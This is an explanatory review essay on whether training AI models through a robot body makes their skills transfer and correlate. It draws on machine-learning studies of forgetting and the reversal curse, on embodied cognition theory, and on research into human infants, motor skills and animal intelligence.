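Training is on-policy if a model learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, and off-policy if it learns from outputs from elsewhere, such as another model's solutions. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 identifies on-policy training as the main cause of the better transfer. This held whether the model learned from rewards or from supervised examples.

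A likely reason is that on-policy training strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it can leave most other behaviour alone. Imitation also pushes the model towards wording that it would rarely have produced. Researchers measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that two versions of a model give to an output y, and the sum is over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if both versions give every output the same probability. On prompts that test instruction following, Huan and colleagues found that the divergence from the original model was 0.283 after imitation without extended reasoning and 0.019 after reinforcement learning.

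They also asked the models to write a resignation email. Reinforcement learning had changed the model's predictions at only 14 words or word fragments in its reply. Imitation had changed them at 158, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long mathematical solution.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that how far a model diverges from its original version on the new task determines how much it forgets, in both language and robot models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that on-policy methods cause less forgetting. But Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question whether divergence fully predicts forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer science questions and found that with reinforcement learning, it kept more of its internal circuits but learned the new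 task more slowly.

The newest study, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), reports that models forget far less under imitation than earlier studies found, if researchers choose training settings that preserve old skills as well as teach new ones. With such settings, imitation was highly competitive with an on-policy method that also learns from demonstrations. The large losses in the mathematics experiment may therefore come partly from its training settings rather than from imitation itself.

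Transfer between two skills therefore depends on the training method and even the settings, not only on the skills themselves. This matters for robot policies because most of them learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

### The reversal curse

Transfer can fail even between tasks that look almost identical. A language model trained on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to answer the question "Who is Bob's wife?" Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse.

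*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse in terms of a relation and its valid inverse, such as "husband of" and "wife of". A model shows the curse if it learns a fact in one direction and can't recall it in the other. The inverse must be valid because some statements don't hold in reverse. For example, "a dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog.

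The cause appears to be word order. Learning to predict the next word in "Alice's husband is Bob" gives a model practice at producing "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", but not at producing "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the models understood inverse relations. When the training data gave information in both orders, accuracy became nearly the same in both directions.

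Researchers can now reduce the reversal curse but have not eliminated it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. Masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, are also less prone to the curse.

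Forward and reversed recall could still correlate strongly across models, because training on more text exposes a model to more facts in each order.

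## Why might learning through a body tie skills together?

A language model can learn that Alice's husband is Bob and still fail to name Bob's wife, because it learned the fact as words in a fixed order. A child who puts a cup into a bowl and takes it out again experiences the same relation from both directions. Researchers in embodied cognition, a programme that spans psychology, philosophy and robotics, think that an organism's body shapes how and what it thinks, and that such differences therefore matter. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, concedes that it is difficult to say anything more precise about the programme as a whole. The programme's main texts don't discuss capability profiles, so a prediction about these profiles has to draw on claims made for other purposes.

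### Three claims about the body

Shapiro later sorted these claims into three themes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* explains in detail.

Conceptualization is the claim that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson based their argument for it on metaphor. People understand unfamiliar things through familiar ones, as when a parent explains an election to a child as a race. Not every concept can be understood through another, so Lakoff and Johnson trace the most basic ones to the experience of moving a human body around. "Up", for example, comes from having a body that stands upright. They concluded that a spherical creature could not form some human concepts, but this has not been tested.

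Replacement is the claim that cognitive science should give up symbols, representations and inference. Its best-known defender in robotics is Rodney Brooks, whose robot Allen had three layers of control. One avoided obstacles, one wandered and one headed for a target. Each connected sensors directly to movement, without first building a model of the room. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes the layers as independent "activity producers" that work in parallel and have little to do with one another.

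Constitution is the claim that the body is part of the cognitive system and doesn't merely influence it. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch took a view of this kind in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They held that sensorimotor activity, the loop of sensing and moving, generates cognition, much as processes that span a bacterium and its surroundings keep the bacterium alive. Their book is a founding text of enactivism, one of the four strands of 4E cognition, which Newen and Gallagher (2026) describe in *4E Cognition* as the idea that cognition is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended.

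Conceptualization matters most for transfer. If many concepts come from bodily experience, richer bodily experience should improve every task that uses them. Constitution matters much less, because a body that only supplies training data could raise a model's scores as much as one that is part of its mind. Replacement, at least in Brooks's version, is a reason to doubt that a body ties skills together, since the layers of his robot Allen shared very little.

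### How symbols get their meaning

The case for conceptualization in AI starts from a puzzle in Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad added that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. Text-only language models learn in a similar way, from large amounts of text alone.

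Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses and build the rest by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". The word "zebra" is then grounded through "horse" and "stripes". This is also a simple mechanism for transfer, because a learner that gets better at recognising stripes will get better at recognising everything whose description includes them.

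Harnad's argument was narrower than its later use suggests. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that it applies only to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad thought neural networks could supply the missing link between names and things. He also says in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for modelling minds, not for AI in general, since a machine that performs well does not need intrinsic meaning. He thought grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but his account did not include motor skills.

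Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, questioned whether the mind needs symbols separate from perception. If the symbol for a dog has meaning only because it calls up memories of seeing dogs, those memories supply all of its meaning. Barsalou therefore proposed that thinking reuses the brain's systems for perceiving and acting. Attention picks out one component of an experience, such as a cat's purr, and memory stores it. Memories of the same component gather into a "simulator", which can recreate it in new combinations. Simulators also form for movements such as lifting and for inner states such as hunger. In this theory, abstract concepts are complex simulations that combine physical and inner events.

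Barsalou calls symbols modal if they use the same systems as the original perception. Words are amodal because nothing about the word "chair" resembles a chair. Barsalou also considers many neural networks amodal, because their random starting weights make the link between input and internal code arbitrary, but he makes an exception for networks that use the same connections for perceiving and thinking. A VLA that processes images, instructions and movements in shared layers may come closer to that exception than a text-only model.

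### The argument for coherent transfer

In *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, Smith and Gasser offer AI designers six lessons from babies: use several senses, develop incrementally, live in a physical world, explore, learn from other people and learn a language. Combined with the claims about concepts, these lessons give four reasons why learning through a body might help with many tasks at once.

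1. One body and one physics lie behind every task. Cups, doors and laundry all obey gravity, and a robot handles them with the same arm. What it learns in one task about friction or about its own reach remains true in the next. Smith and Gasser give the example of location. Two objects can't occupy the same place, and young children use this fact to work out which object a new word refers to. Written tasks share grammar and vocabulary, but the rules of chess place no constraint on a poem.
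2. Actions produce their own test data. Sheya and Smith (2010) describe how a baby who keeps shaking a rattle learns to control its arm, to bring the rattle into view and to match the sight with the sound. Someone who only watches sees that two events occur together. By acting, a learner can check whether one causes the other.
3. Several senses cross-check each other. When you turn an apple in your hand, its appearance changes in step with its feel. Each sense therefore gives the other something to learn from, without a teacher. Smith and Gasser cite babies who had played with transparent containers and later coped better with transparent boxes.
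4. Abstract concepts reuse sensorimotor ones. If people understand elections through races and justice through simulated events, a better grasp of the physical side should also improve the abstract side.

The first three reasons concern the physical world, so they predict transfer between physical tasks and perhaps some improvement on written questions about objects and space. Only the reuse of sensorimotor concepts predicts transfer to algebra or law. Embodied cognition could therefore be right about robots' physical skills even if it is wrong about their reasoning.

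Smith and Gasser's lesson about language weakens the case for reuse. They point out that "dig" and "dog" sound alike but have unrelated meanings. This arbitrariness may be useful, because distinct labels help a child separate categories that overlap in experience. They suggest that language may also help children learn other symbol systems, including the one used in algebra. A text-trained model already has this route to abstract thought, and is trained on far more language than any child encounters.

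Current robot training also meets only some of the argument's conditions. Most VLAs learn by imitation, so they don't choose the actions that produce their data, although reinforcement learning comes closer to meeting this condition. Standard recordings may also lack touch data to cross-check with vision. Multi-task training typically mixes tasks from the start, whereas Smith and Gasser think the order in which babies gain new senses and movements affects the result.

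Some of the benefits, however, may not require a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for research on complete agents, and proposes operating systems and databases as alternative environments. A coding agent also tests the effects of its own actions when it runs a program and reads the error message. If such an agent's skills become more closely linked, the cause may be taking actions in general rather than having a body.

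### From shared knowledge to correlated profiles

Transfer alone doesn't make profiles correlated, because systems must also differ in how much of the shared knowledge they have. A small model makes this precise. Suppose that a group of systems have the same scale but differ in sensorimotor knowledge, b, whose variance is B. Their scores on physical task i and abstract task j, measured as distances from the group's average, are

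xᵢ = b + eᵢ

yⱼ = a + λb + uⱼ

Here a is an ability that only abstract tasks use, and eᵢ and uⱼ are skills specific to one task. These all have variance 1 and are independent of b and of each other. The number λ is the extent to which abstract tasks reuse sensorimotor knowledge. The correlations are then

r(physical, physical) = B / (B + 1)

r(physical, abstract) = λB / √[(B + 1)(λ²B + 2)]

r(abstract, abstract) = (λ²B + 1) / (λ²B + 2)

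| Variance of sensorimotor knowledge, B | Reuse, λ | Two physical tasks | One physical, one abstract | Two abstract tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Reuse does not affect the correlation between physical tasks and only modestly affects the correlation between abstract ones. Its clearest sign is that the correlation between physical and abstract scores rises from zero to 0.41, but this is reliable only among systems of similar scale.

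In the last row, abstract tasks fully reuse sensorimotor knowledge, but the systems have nearly the same amount of it, so both correlations that involve physical tasks almost disappear. Abstract tasks still correlate with one another at 0.52, almost entirely because of the ability that only they use. The same pattern could appear if laboratories all train on the same robot data. Their policies might benefit greatly from a shared understanding of physics, but it would do little to make their scores correlate.

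### Does the body contribute to meaning or only accompany it?

Much of the evidence for Barsalou's view comes from people's reactions to words. Reading "kick" activates areas of the brain that control kicking. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences such as "open the drawer" made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when their movement matched the one the sentence described. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect.

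In 2008, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza interpreted the brain studies differently. On their account, understanding "kick" makes you think of moving your leg, and this thought activates the motor system, but the activity isn't part of the concept. If activity spreads only from the word to the movement, practising the movement will not improve anyone's understanding of the word.

Researchers have tested whether understanding depends on the sensory and motor systems by disturbing those systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites studies in which magnetic stimulation of motor areas affected people's comprehension of action words. In another experiment, visual interference made people worse at questions such as "Does a swan have a beak?" but not at questions such as "Does a swan lay eggs?" These results suggest that sensorimotor systems contribute to understanding. The swan experiment also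 shows that their role is limited, because people could answer a factual question about the same animal just as well despite the interference.

The action-sentence effect did not replicate when Richard Morey, Kaschak and many colleagues repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. They reported in 2022 that no laboratory had found a reliable effect and that the combined estimate was essentially zero. This removes one of the best-known behavioural results supporting embodied concepts, but it does not affect the interference studies.

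Other critics distinguish a concept from a conception, the typical features that people associate with it. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", while a fondness for parties is at most part of the conception. Knowing how to hold a pan may likewise not be part of the meaning of "pan". The distinction matters for a theory of meaning but less for predicting test scores, since knowing how to hold a pan helps a robot in the kitchen either way. Abstract concepts such as justice are a harder case. Barsalou has offered an account of them based on simulation, but the debate is unsettled, and transfer from robot training to general reasoning depends on the answer.

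### Can a mind do without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, accepts that some thinking depends on the body but rejects the claim that all thinking does. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images, and sees no good reason why it could not think about arithmetic, logic, causes or its own existence. It would lack a full concept of red or of dancing and would not know how to ride a bicycle. If it could exchange text with others, it could also think about Barack Obama or water, because other speakers' words would connect it to them.

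Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking on tasks that don't require them. In people they sometimes do, as when a mental picture helps with a mathematical problem. In language models he expects little improvement. The text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4, for example, scored similarly on standardised exams. Chalmers suggests a stricter comparison, in which a text-only model receives all of an image-reading model's image data written out as text. If both models are powerful enough and similar in size and architecture, he expects them to do about equally well on text tasks.

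That argument concerns the format of information, not the amount. A robot may gather information that nobody has written down, such as how hard it can squeeze a particular paper cup before the cup buckles. Embodied training could therefore improve a model even if Chalmers is right, but any advantage on text tasks should disappear once the same information is available in words.

Chalmers also notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a text-only model's representations for physical action, with only brief further training. If a model already learns much of the relevant structure from text, training it through a body adds less. The ease of adaptation also helps explain why a VLA that starts from a web-trained model can learn control.

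### What language models know about smell and movement

Experiments can partly show how much sensory and motor information ordinary text contains. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,442 words, including "flower", "justice" and "swing". The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings covered the senses and movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or with actions of the torso.

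GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times, following the same instructions as people. The researchers compared each set of ratings with those of individual people. The table counts a model as human-level on a feature if they found no evidence that it agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other.

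| Kind of feature | Features | Human-level results, all four models | Human-level results, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Emotional tone, arousal, dominance, size, gender, concreteness, imageability | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | Touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight, sensations inside the body | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | Foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, head, torso | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

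GPT-4 produced all six human-level results on sensory and motor features. Although it had no sense of touch, its ratings for touch agreed with people's ratings more closely than those ratings agreed with one another.

Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models arrange words relative to one another. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people place pasta nearer to noodles when they consider all the senses together. The two OpenAI models matched people's arrangements almost as well on sensory features as on non-sensorimotor ones, but much less well on motor features. The Google models matched them much less well on both sensory and motor features.

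Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on features closely linked to sight in people's ratings, and the strength of that link accounts for about 70% of the variance in improvement across the 18 features. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, it accounts for 26%. Xu and colleagues caution that they could not isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclosed too little about how they trained the models. Images also can't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-4 closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap with people on taste, which has almost no link with sight.

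The researchers offer two explanations for the weak motor results. One is that people may seldom describe movements in words, so more detailed text could improve the results. The other is that knowledge of movement may depend on making movements, so only a body could supply it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because none of its models had trained on robot data. Its models are also several generations old, and a rating of the word "grasp" is a poor test of whether a system can pick up an object.

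*conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a 2023 study by Suresh and colleagues, which found that people's concepts kept much the same structure from one task to another, while those of language models at the time did not. The post attributes the difference to a "conceptual core" that people gain from sensing and acting. But there was no embodied model for comparison, so the difference could equally come from the way language models represent words, which changes with the surrounding text. Such coherence within one system is also not the same as correlation across systems, although both could result from a shared body of knowledge.

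### Skills that belong to one body

Embodied cognition also gives reasons to expect that skills won't transfer coherently. If concepts depend on the body, as conceptualization implies, then what a wheeled robot with two fingers learns may be of little use to a humanoid. Some knowledge may also be in the body rather than the control system. Smith and Gasser cite passive walkers, machines whose legs swing like coupled pendulums and produce a walking motion by themselves. Because that skill lies in the mechanics of the legs, it can't help with folding laundry.

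Brooks's robots show how several skills can coexist in one body without drawing on common knowledge. Smith (2005), in *Cognition as a dynamic system*, gives a related reason to expect skills to be specific to particular tasks. Smith emphasises behaviour that organises itself within a task, in contrast to theories of stable concepts that exist apart from perceiving and acting. If each skill arises from a particular combination of body, task and surroundings, less may carry over when the task changes.

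Supporters of shared representations reply that such control works only for simple behaviour. The philosopher Mohan Matthen argues that if an animal has learned the way from A to B and from A to C, and then works out how to get from B to C, it must somehow represent how the three places relate. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argue similarly that imagining what would happen if you sawed through a tree in a certain direction requires a representation, because no sensor can detect an event that hasn't occurred. Robot tasks that require planning may therefore have more in common than tasks that require only quick reactions.

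Modern robot policies also differ from Allen in that one network often learns all the tasks, so training on one task can improve or damage performance on others. The two expectations are compatible if transfer is strong between tasks for the same body and weak between bodies. Correlations would then depend on the sample, and scores from many different robots could look less correlated than scores from policies that all control the same arm.

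### Testable predictions

The theory and its critics disagree about results that researchers could measure.

1. Robot training on some physical tasks should improve performance on others, and by more than text and images about the same activities would. If the two kinds of training help equally, the body adds nothing beyond information that text and images can also carry.
2. A policy that chooses its own actions should transfer more than a copy that trains on recordings of those actions. Both copies would see the same data, so only the choosing would differ. An agent that acts only in software would show whether the benefit requires a body.
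3. Touch sensors during training should improve later performance on tasks that the robot performs with cameras alone. If touch helps only while the sensors are on, the senses are not teaching each other.
4. A model that trains with a robot arm should move closer to people in its ratings of how much words involve the hand and arm, and less so for the legs or mouth. Equal improvement on every feature would suggest a general effect of further training.
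5. Transfer should be greater between similar bodies than between very different ones. If the difference between bodies hardly matters, what policies share is probably knowledge of objects or instructions rather than control of a particular body.
6. Robot training should improve abstract reasoning, especially where it borrows from space, force or movement. Chalmers's argument implies that a sufficiently powerful text-only model would do just as well if it received the same information in words.
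7. Among models of similar scale that differ in how much they learned from robot data, scores on physical tasks should correlate with one another. They should also correlate with scores on abstract tasks if abstract concepts really do reuse sensorimotor ones. If only the physical scores correlate, embodied training ties together a robot's physical skills without tying them to its reasoning.

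## Are skills correlated in people and animals?

People and animals learn through a body. If having one body in one physical world links skills, what an infant learns in one task should carry over to others, and people who are good at one physical skill should tend to be good at the rest. Developmental psychologists have tested for this transfer, and motor-skill researchers have measured correlations between skills.

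### Kittens that walk and kittens that ride

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself to learn to use its eyes. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked, while its partner sat in a gondola that a system of bars moved through the same turns. Both kittens saw much the same scene, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw by moving.

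Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders chose roughly at random. The riders also did not stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

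The result supports the claim that acting teaches something that watching doesn't. It applies less directly to robot policies that learn by imitation, because their recordings include the commands that produced each change of view, information the riding kittens lacked. The experiment therefore can't show whether a learner has to choose its movements or only know which movement caused which view.

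### What changes when babies crawl

Babies start to crawl at different ages, so researchers can compare infants of the same age with and without experience of moving around. Adolph cites a 1984 study of infants aged 7.5 to 8.5 months on the visual cliff. Of those with about 11 days of crawling experience, 35% avoided the deep side, compared with 65% of those with about 41 days.

Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, gave further evidence that experience matters more than age. Babies who had moved around only in a wheeled walker also became wary of heights. One infant with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness while he could not move about.

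A 2000 review by Joseph Campos and colleagues linked crawling to much more than infants' responses to heights. Infants who could move around were better at searching for hidden objects, noticed their own motion from the way the scene flowed past them, and were more likely to look where an adult pointed. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) added spatial thinking, memory, and social and emotional development to the list.

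Embodied cognition predicts these wide effects, but they needn't mean that the skill of crawling transfers. A baby who crawls loses sight of toys and finds them again, and hears warnings from a parent across the room. Each experience could train a separate ability. In that case, crawling helps by giving the baby more varied practice.

### Slopes and gaps

In a 1997 study, Karen Adolph tested transfer more directly by following infants from their first weeks of crawling to their first weeks of walking. She watched them on a walkway that she could tilt from 0° to 36°. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep for them. After weeks of practice, they crawled down the safe slopes and slid down or avoided the risky ones. When the same babies learned to walk, they tried to walk down slopes that they had recently refused to crawl down. They again made fewer errors with practice,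 but improved no faster than they had as crawlers.

Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, then compared sitting and crawling postures in a single session. Nineteen nine-month-olds, who averaged 104 days' experience of sitting and 45 of crawling, reached for toys across a gap 76 cm deep. The gap ranged from 0 to 90 cm wide and had no safety glass, so an experimenter caught the babies who fell.

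Adolph first found each baby's limit in each posture, the widest gap it could manage on at least two thirds of attempts. The limit averaged 26.6 cm for sitting and 10.1 cm for crawling. She counted anything wider as risky, so the same gap could be safe for a baby when it sat and risky when it crawled.

| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 104 days | 45 days |
| Chance of falling at 12 cm past the limit | 93% | 94% |
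| Falls, as a share of trials with risky gaps | 19% | 61% |

The danger was about equal in the two postures, but the babies judged it well only when they sat. Six of them tried to crawl across every gap, including the 90 cm one. Even when Adolph repeated a gap straight after a fall, the babies tried it again 88% of the time. A second experiment with 17 infants and a new apparatus found the same pattern. Eight of those infants fell into the widest gap when crawling but not when sitting.

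Crawling probably doesn't teach babies a general fear of heights, or general knowledge that bodies fall through empty space, because either would have protected them in both postures. Adolph argues that each posture is a separate balance problem. Babies pivot at the hips when sitting, the wrists when crawling and the ankles when standing, and each posture uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) describes a later experiment with a real drop-off of up to 90 cm, in which experienced crawlers refused drops that were too large for them, while new walkers stepped off even the highest.

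Within a posture, though, learning was very flexible. The babies on the slopes grew and became more skilled every week, so a slope that was risky one week could be safe the next, yet their judgments kept improving. A control group without regular practice on the slopes did just as well, so ordinary crawling on flat floors had prepared them for slopes they had never seen. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) calls this flexibility "learning to learn".

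These results come from small samples and only from balance tasks, so they don't rule out the wider benefits that Campos and colleagues describe. But they fit the expectation that skills transfer well between tasks that use a body in the same way and poorly when the control problem changes, as it did for these babies even though their bodies and the physics stayed the same.

### Correlations among motor skills

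Adolph's experiments don't show whether the babies who sat best also crawled best. Evidence on correlations comes from testing the same people on many motor tasks. *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis* (Hands, McIntyre and Parker, 2018) traces the idea of a general athletic ability to the early twentieth century and describes how it lost favour. In 1930, Robert Seashore tested 50 adults on eight fine motor skills and found an average correlation of only 0.25. In 1961, Franklin Henry found almost no correlation between how quickly people react and how fast they then move.

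Henry concluded that even coordination and agility are specific to particular tasks. Under this view, the specificity hypothesis, an all-round athlete has many separate abilities rather than a large amount of one. Edwin Fleishman's *An analysis of positioning movements and static reactions* (1958) also found low correlations among 24 fine motor tasks. Over his career, he sorted motor performance into 11 psychomotor abilities, such as control precision, and nine physical ones, such as static strength. His classification is less extreme than complete specificity because each ability serves several tasks.

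A more recent test gave similar results. In *Exploration of the Specificity of Motor Skills Hypothesis* (2021), Sigmundsson, Newell and colleagues tested 80 Norwegian children, aged about eight, on 12 tasks from two standard test batteries, including threading a lace, throwing a beanbag into a box and standing on one leg. Of the 66 correlations between tasks, 60 are positive, but they average only 0.17 and the highest is about 0.45. The first principal component accounted for 25% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.18 by the earlier conversion.

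Some of this weakness comes from the tests. Both batteries include walking heel to toe along a line, but one measures time and the other counts correct steps, and the two scores correlated at just 0.23. Nearly every child got a perfect score on the step-counting version, so there was little variation in its scores to correlate with any other task. Measurement noise also lowers correlations. If each task had a reliability of only 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average correlation to 0.34, which is still below the uncorrected 0.45 to 0.50 that is usual for mental tests.

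A broad set of motor tests can predict another broad set fairly well even though single tests predict each other poorly, because a total score averages out much of what is peculiar to each task. The children's total scores on the two batteries correlated at 0.46. If every pair of tasks correlated at exactly 0.17, totals of four and eight tasks would correlate at about 0.53.

### Is there a general motor factor after all?

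Hands and colleagues think researchers gave up on the idea of general motor ability too soon. They argue that differences in practice, fitness and task difficulty, or tests with a narrow range of scores, can hide a real connection between motor skills. They also cite several analyses that found a general factor. In one, with 1,619 ten-year-olds and ten tasks, a single factor explained 45% of the variance. In another, with 330 adolescents and 13 tasks, the figure was 45.5% for boys and 59.5% for girls.

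Both of these shares come from second-order analyses, which first group the tasks into a few broad factors and then look for a factor behind those groups, so they don't measure the same thing as the 40 to 50% for human intelligence. Four broad factors that correlate at only 0.27 would give a first component that explains 45% of their variance. In an older test battery, a general factor explains about 70% of the common variance, which excludes variance specific to a single task.

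Age can also make motor skills look more closely related than they are. In a sample of children aged 6 to 17, the older ones will do better at almost everything, which raises the correlations between skills unless researchers adjust for age. The evidence fits a general motor factor that is only weakly related to performance on any single task.

### Motor and cognitive skills in children

If abstract thought reuses bodily knowledge, children with better motor skills should also tend to have better cognitive skills. In 2015, Irene van der Fels and colleagues reviewed studies of both kinds of skill in children aged 4 to 16. For many pairs of motor and cognitive skills, they found either no correlation or too little evidence to judge. The better-supported correlations involved complex motor skills and higher-order cognitive skills, and were stronger before puberty.

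Maurer and Roebers (2019), in *Towards a better understanding of the association between motor skills*, offer a likely reason. They studied five- and six-year-olds' executive functions, the mental processes that keep attention on a goal and suppress unhelpful responses. These functions were more closely linked to difficult motor tasks than to easy ones, which children perform more automatically. This suggests that thinking helps with unfamiliar movement, the reverse of what the theory of reuse requires. General maturation could also raise both motor and executive function scores.

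The same idea may explain why mental tests correlate more than motor tests do. Most mental tests set new problems, which demand attention whatever their subject. Many motor tests use movements that people have practised for years. If so, whether tasks are new or practised matters more than having a body.

### General intelligence in animals

Animals are another useful comparison because they have bodies but no schooling or language. The older view was that an animal's mind is a collection of specialised adaptations. For example, a digging wasp measures the hole where it will leave its larva and prey, and if interrupted, it has to start the whole sequence again. Some birds that store food have excellent spatial memory without being unusually clever in other ways.

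In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) argue that this is incomplete. They report that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with a general factor, but they think researchers still have to show, especially in primates, that it reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. They also warn that a skill learned by general means can become automatic and then look like a built-in specialisation. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not.

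Critics objected to inferring a single mental ability from correlations. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Thomson's bonds and mutualism support this objection, since both produce positive correlations without any single ability. Burkart and colleagues accept that mutualism could explain their evidence, and add that larger brains take longer to mature, so abilities have more time to strengthen each other. Another reply, *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), criticizes the review for neglecting substantial evidence from birds.

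The size of the correlations matters more here than the dispute over their causes. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found a small average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287.

Noise may again be part of the reason. An animal can fail a test because it is hungry, frightened or bored, and researchers know fairly little about how consistent such scores are. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* could draw on only 44 studies of 25 species. If scores on two tests each had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.18. The animal data therefore can't establish that general ability is weak, but they also provide no evidence that having a body makes it strong.

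### A shared body is not enough

| Learners and tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| People, mental tests (Ilić and Gignac) | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 50 adults, eight fine motor skills (Seashore) | 0.25 |
| 80 children, 12 motor tasks (Sigmundsson and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| Animals, cognitive tests (Poirier) | 0.185 |

These people and animals all have bodies and practise many tasks from birth, yet the lowest human correlations are for the skills that use the body most. A body alone therefore doesn't produce strongly correlated skills, which weighs against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that learning to act in one physical world is enough to make abilities correlate.

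The correlation of 0.17 between physical tasks is much weaker evidence against transfer. In the earlier model of sensorimotor knowledge, it means that shared knowledge varies only about a fifth as much from child to child as task-specific skill does. Shared knowledge may contribute little to each task, or it may contribute a lot but vary little because eight-year-olds have all learned much the same things, such as that dropped objects fall.

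There is also no control group of people who learned without a body, so early bodily experience may cause some of the correlation among mental tests.

People also differ in ways that AI models do not, which could make robot policies' physical skills more correlated than people's. Genes, health, motivation and muscle strength all affect people's motor scores. A strong child and a nimble one will excel at different tasks however well each has learned, and people choose their own hobbies. Two policies that control the same robot arm have identical motors, and a developer can train both on the same mixture of tasks.

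AI models also differ far more in size than healthy adult brains, which could raise correlations among robot policies well above 0.17 even without transfer. The human figures are a better guide to policies that are similar in size but trained on different tasks.

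## Does training a robot on many tasks help it with other tasks?

Researchers train one copy of a robot policy on a single task and another copy on many tasks, then give both the same test. This comparison measures transfer, or how much training on some tasks helps with others, but it doesn't measure how correlated the robot's capabilities are.

### How other tasks can help

Perception is the easiest thing for tasks to share. A policy has to find the handle of a mug whether it is going to wash the mug, fill it or put it away. In *RynnBrain 1.1*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared two policies trained on the same robot demonstrations with the same settings. One started from Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model, and the other from RynnBrain 1.1, which is Qwen3.5 after further training on skills such as locating objects in three dimensions and choosing where a gripper should make contact.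 That further training taught the model to output text, boxes, points and paths rather than robot commands. On three long tasks, the policy that started from Qwen3.5 succeeded in 36 of 60 trials, and the one that started from RynnBrain 1.1 succeeded in 52 of 60.

Tasks also reuse movements. A policy that can open a fridge has already learned much of what it needs to open a cupboard.

A third benefit is recovery from mistakes. Demonstrations mostly show people succeeding, so a policy that fumbles an object may end up in a situation its training data didn't cover. Data from other tasks contain more examples of dropped objects, awkward grips and second attempts. Recovery matters most in long tasks. Suppose a task has 13 steps, and at each step the policy has a 5% chance of making a mistake it can't recover from. It will finish 0.95¹³, or 51%, of its attempts. If it learns from other tasks how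 to recover from half of those mistakes, it will finish 0.975¹³, or 72%.

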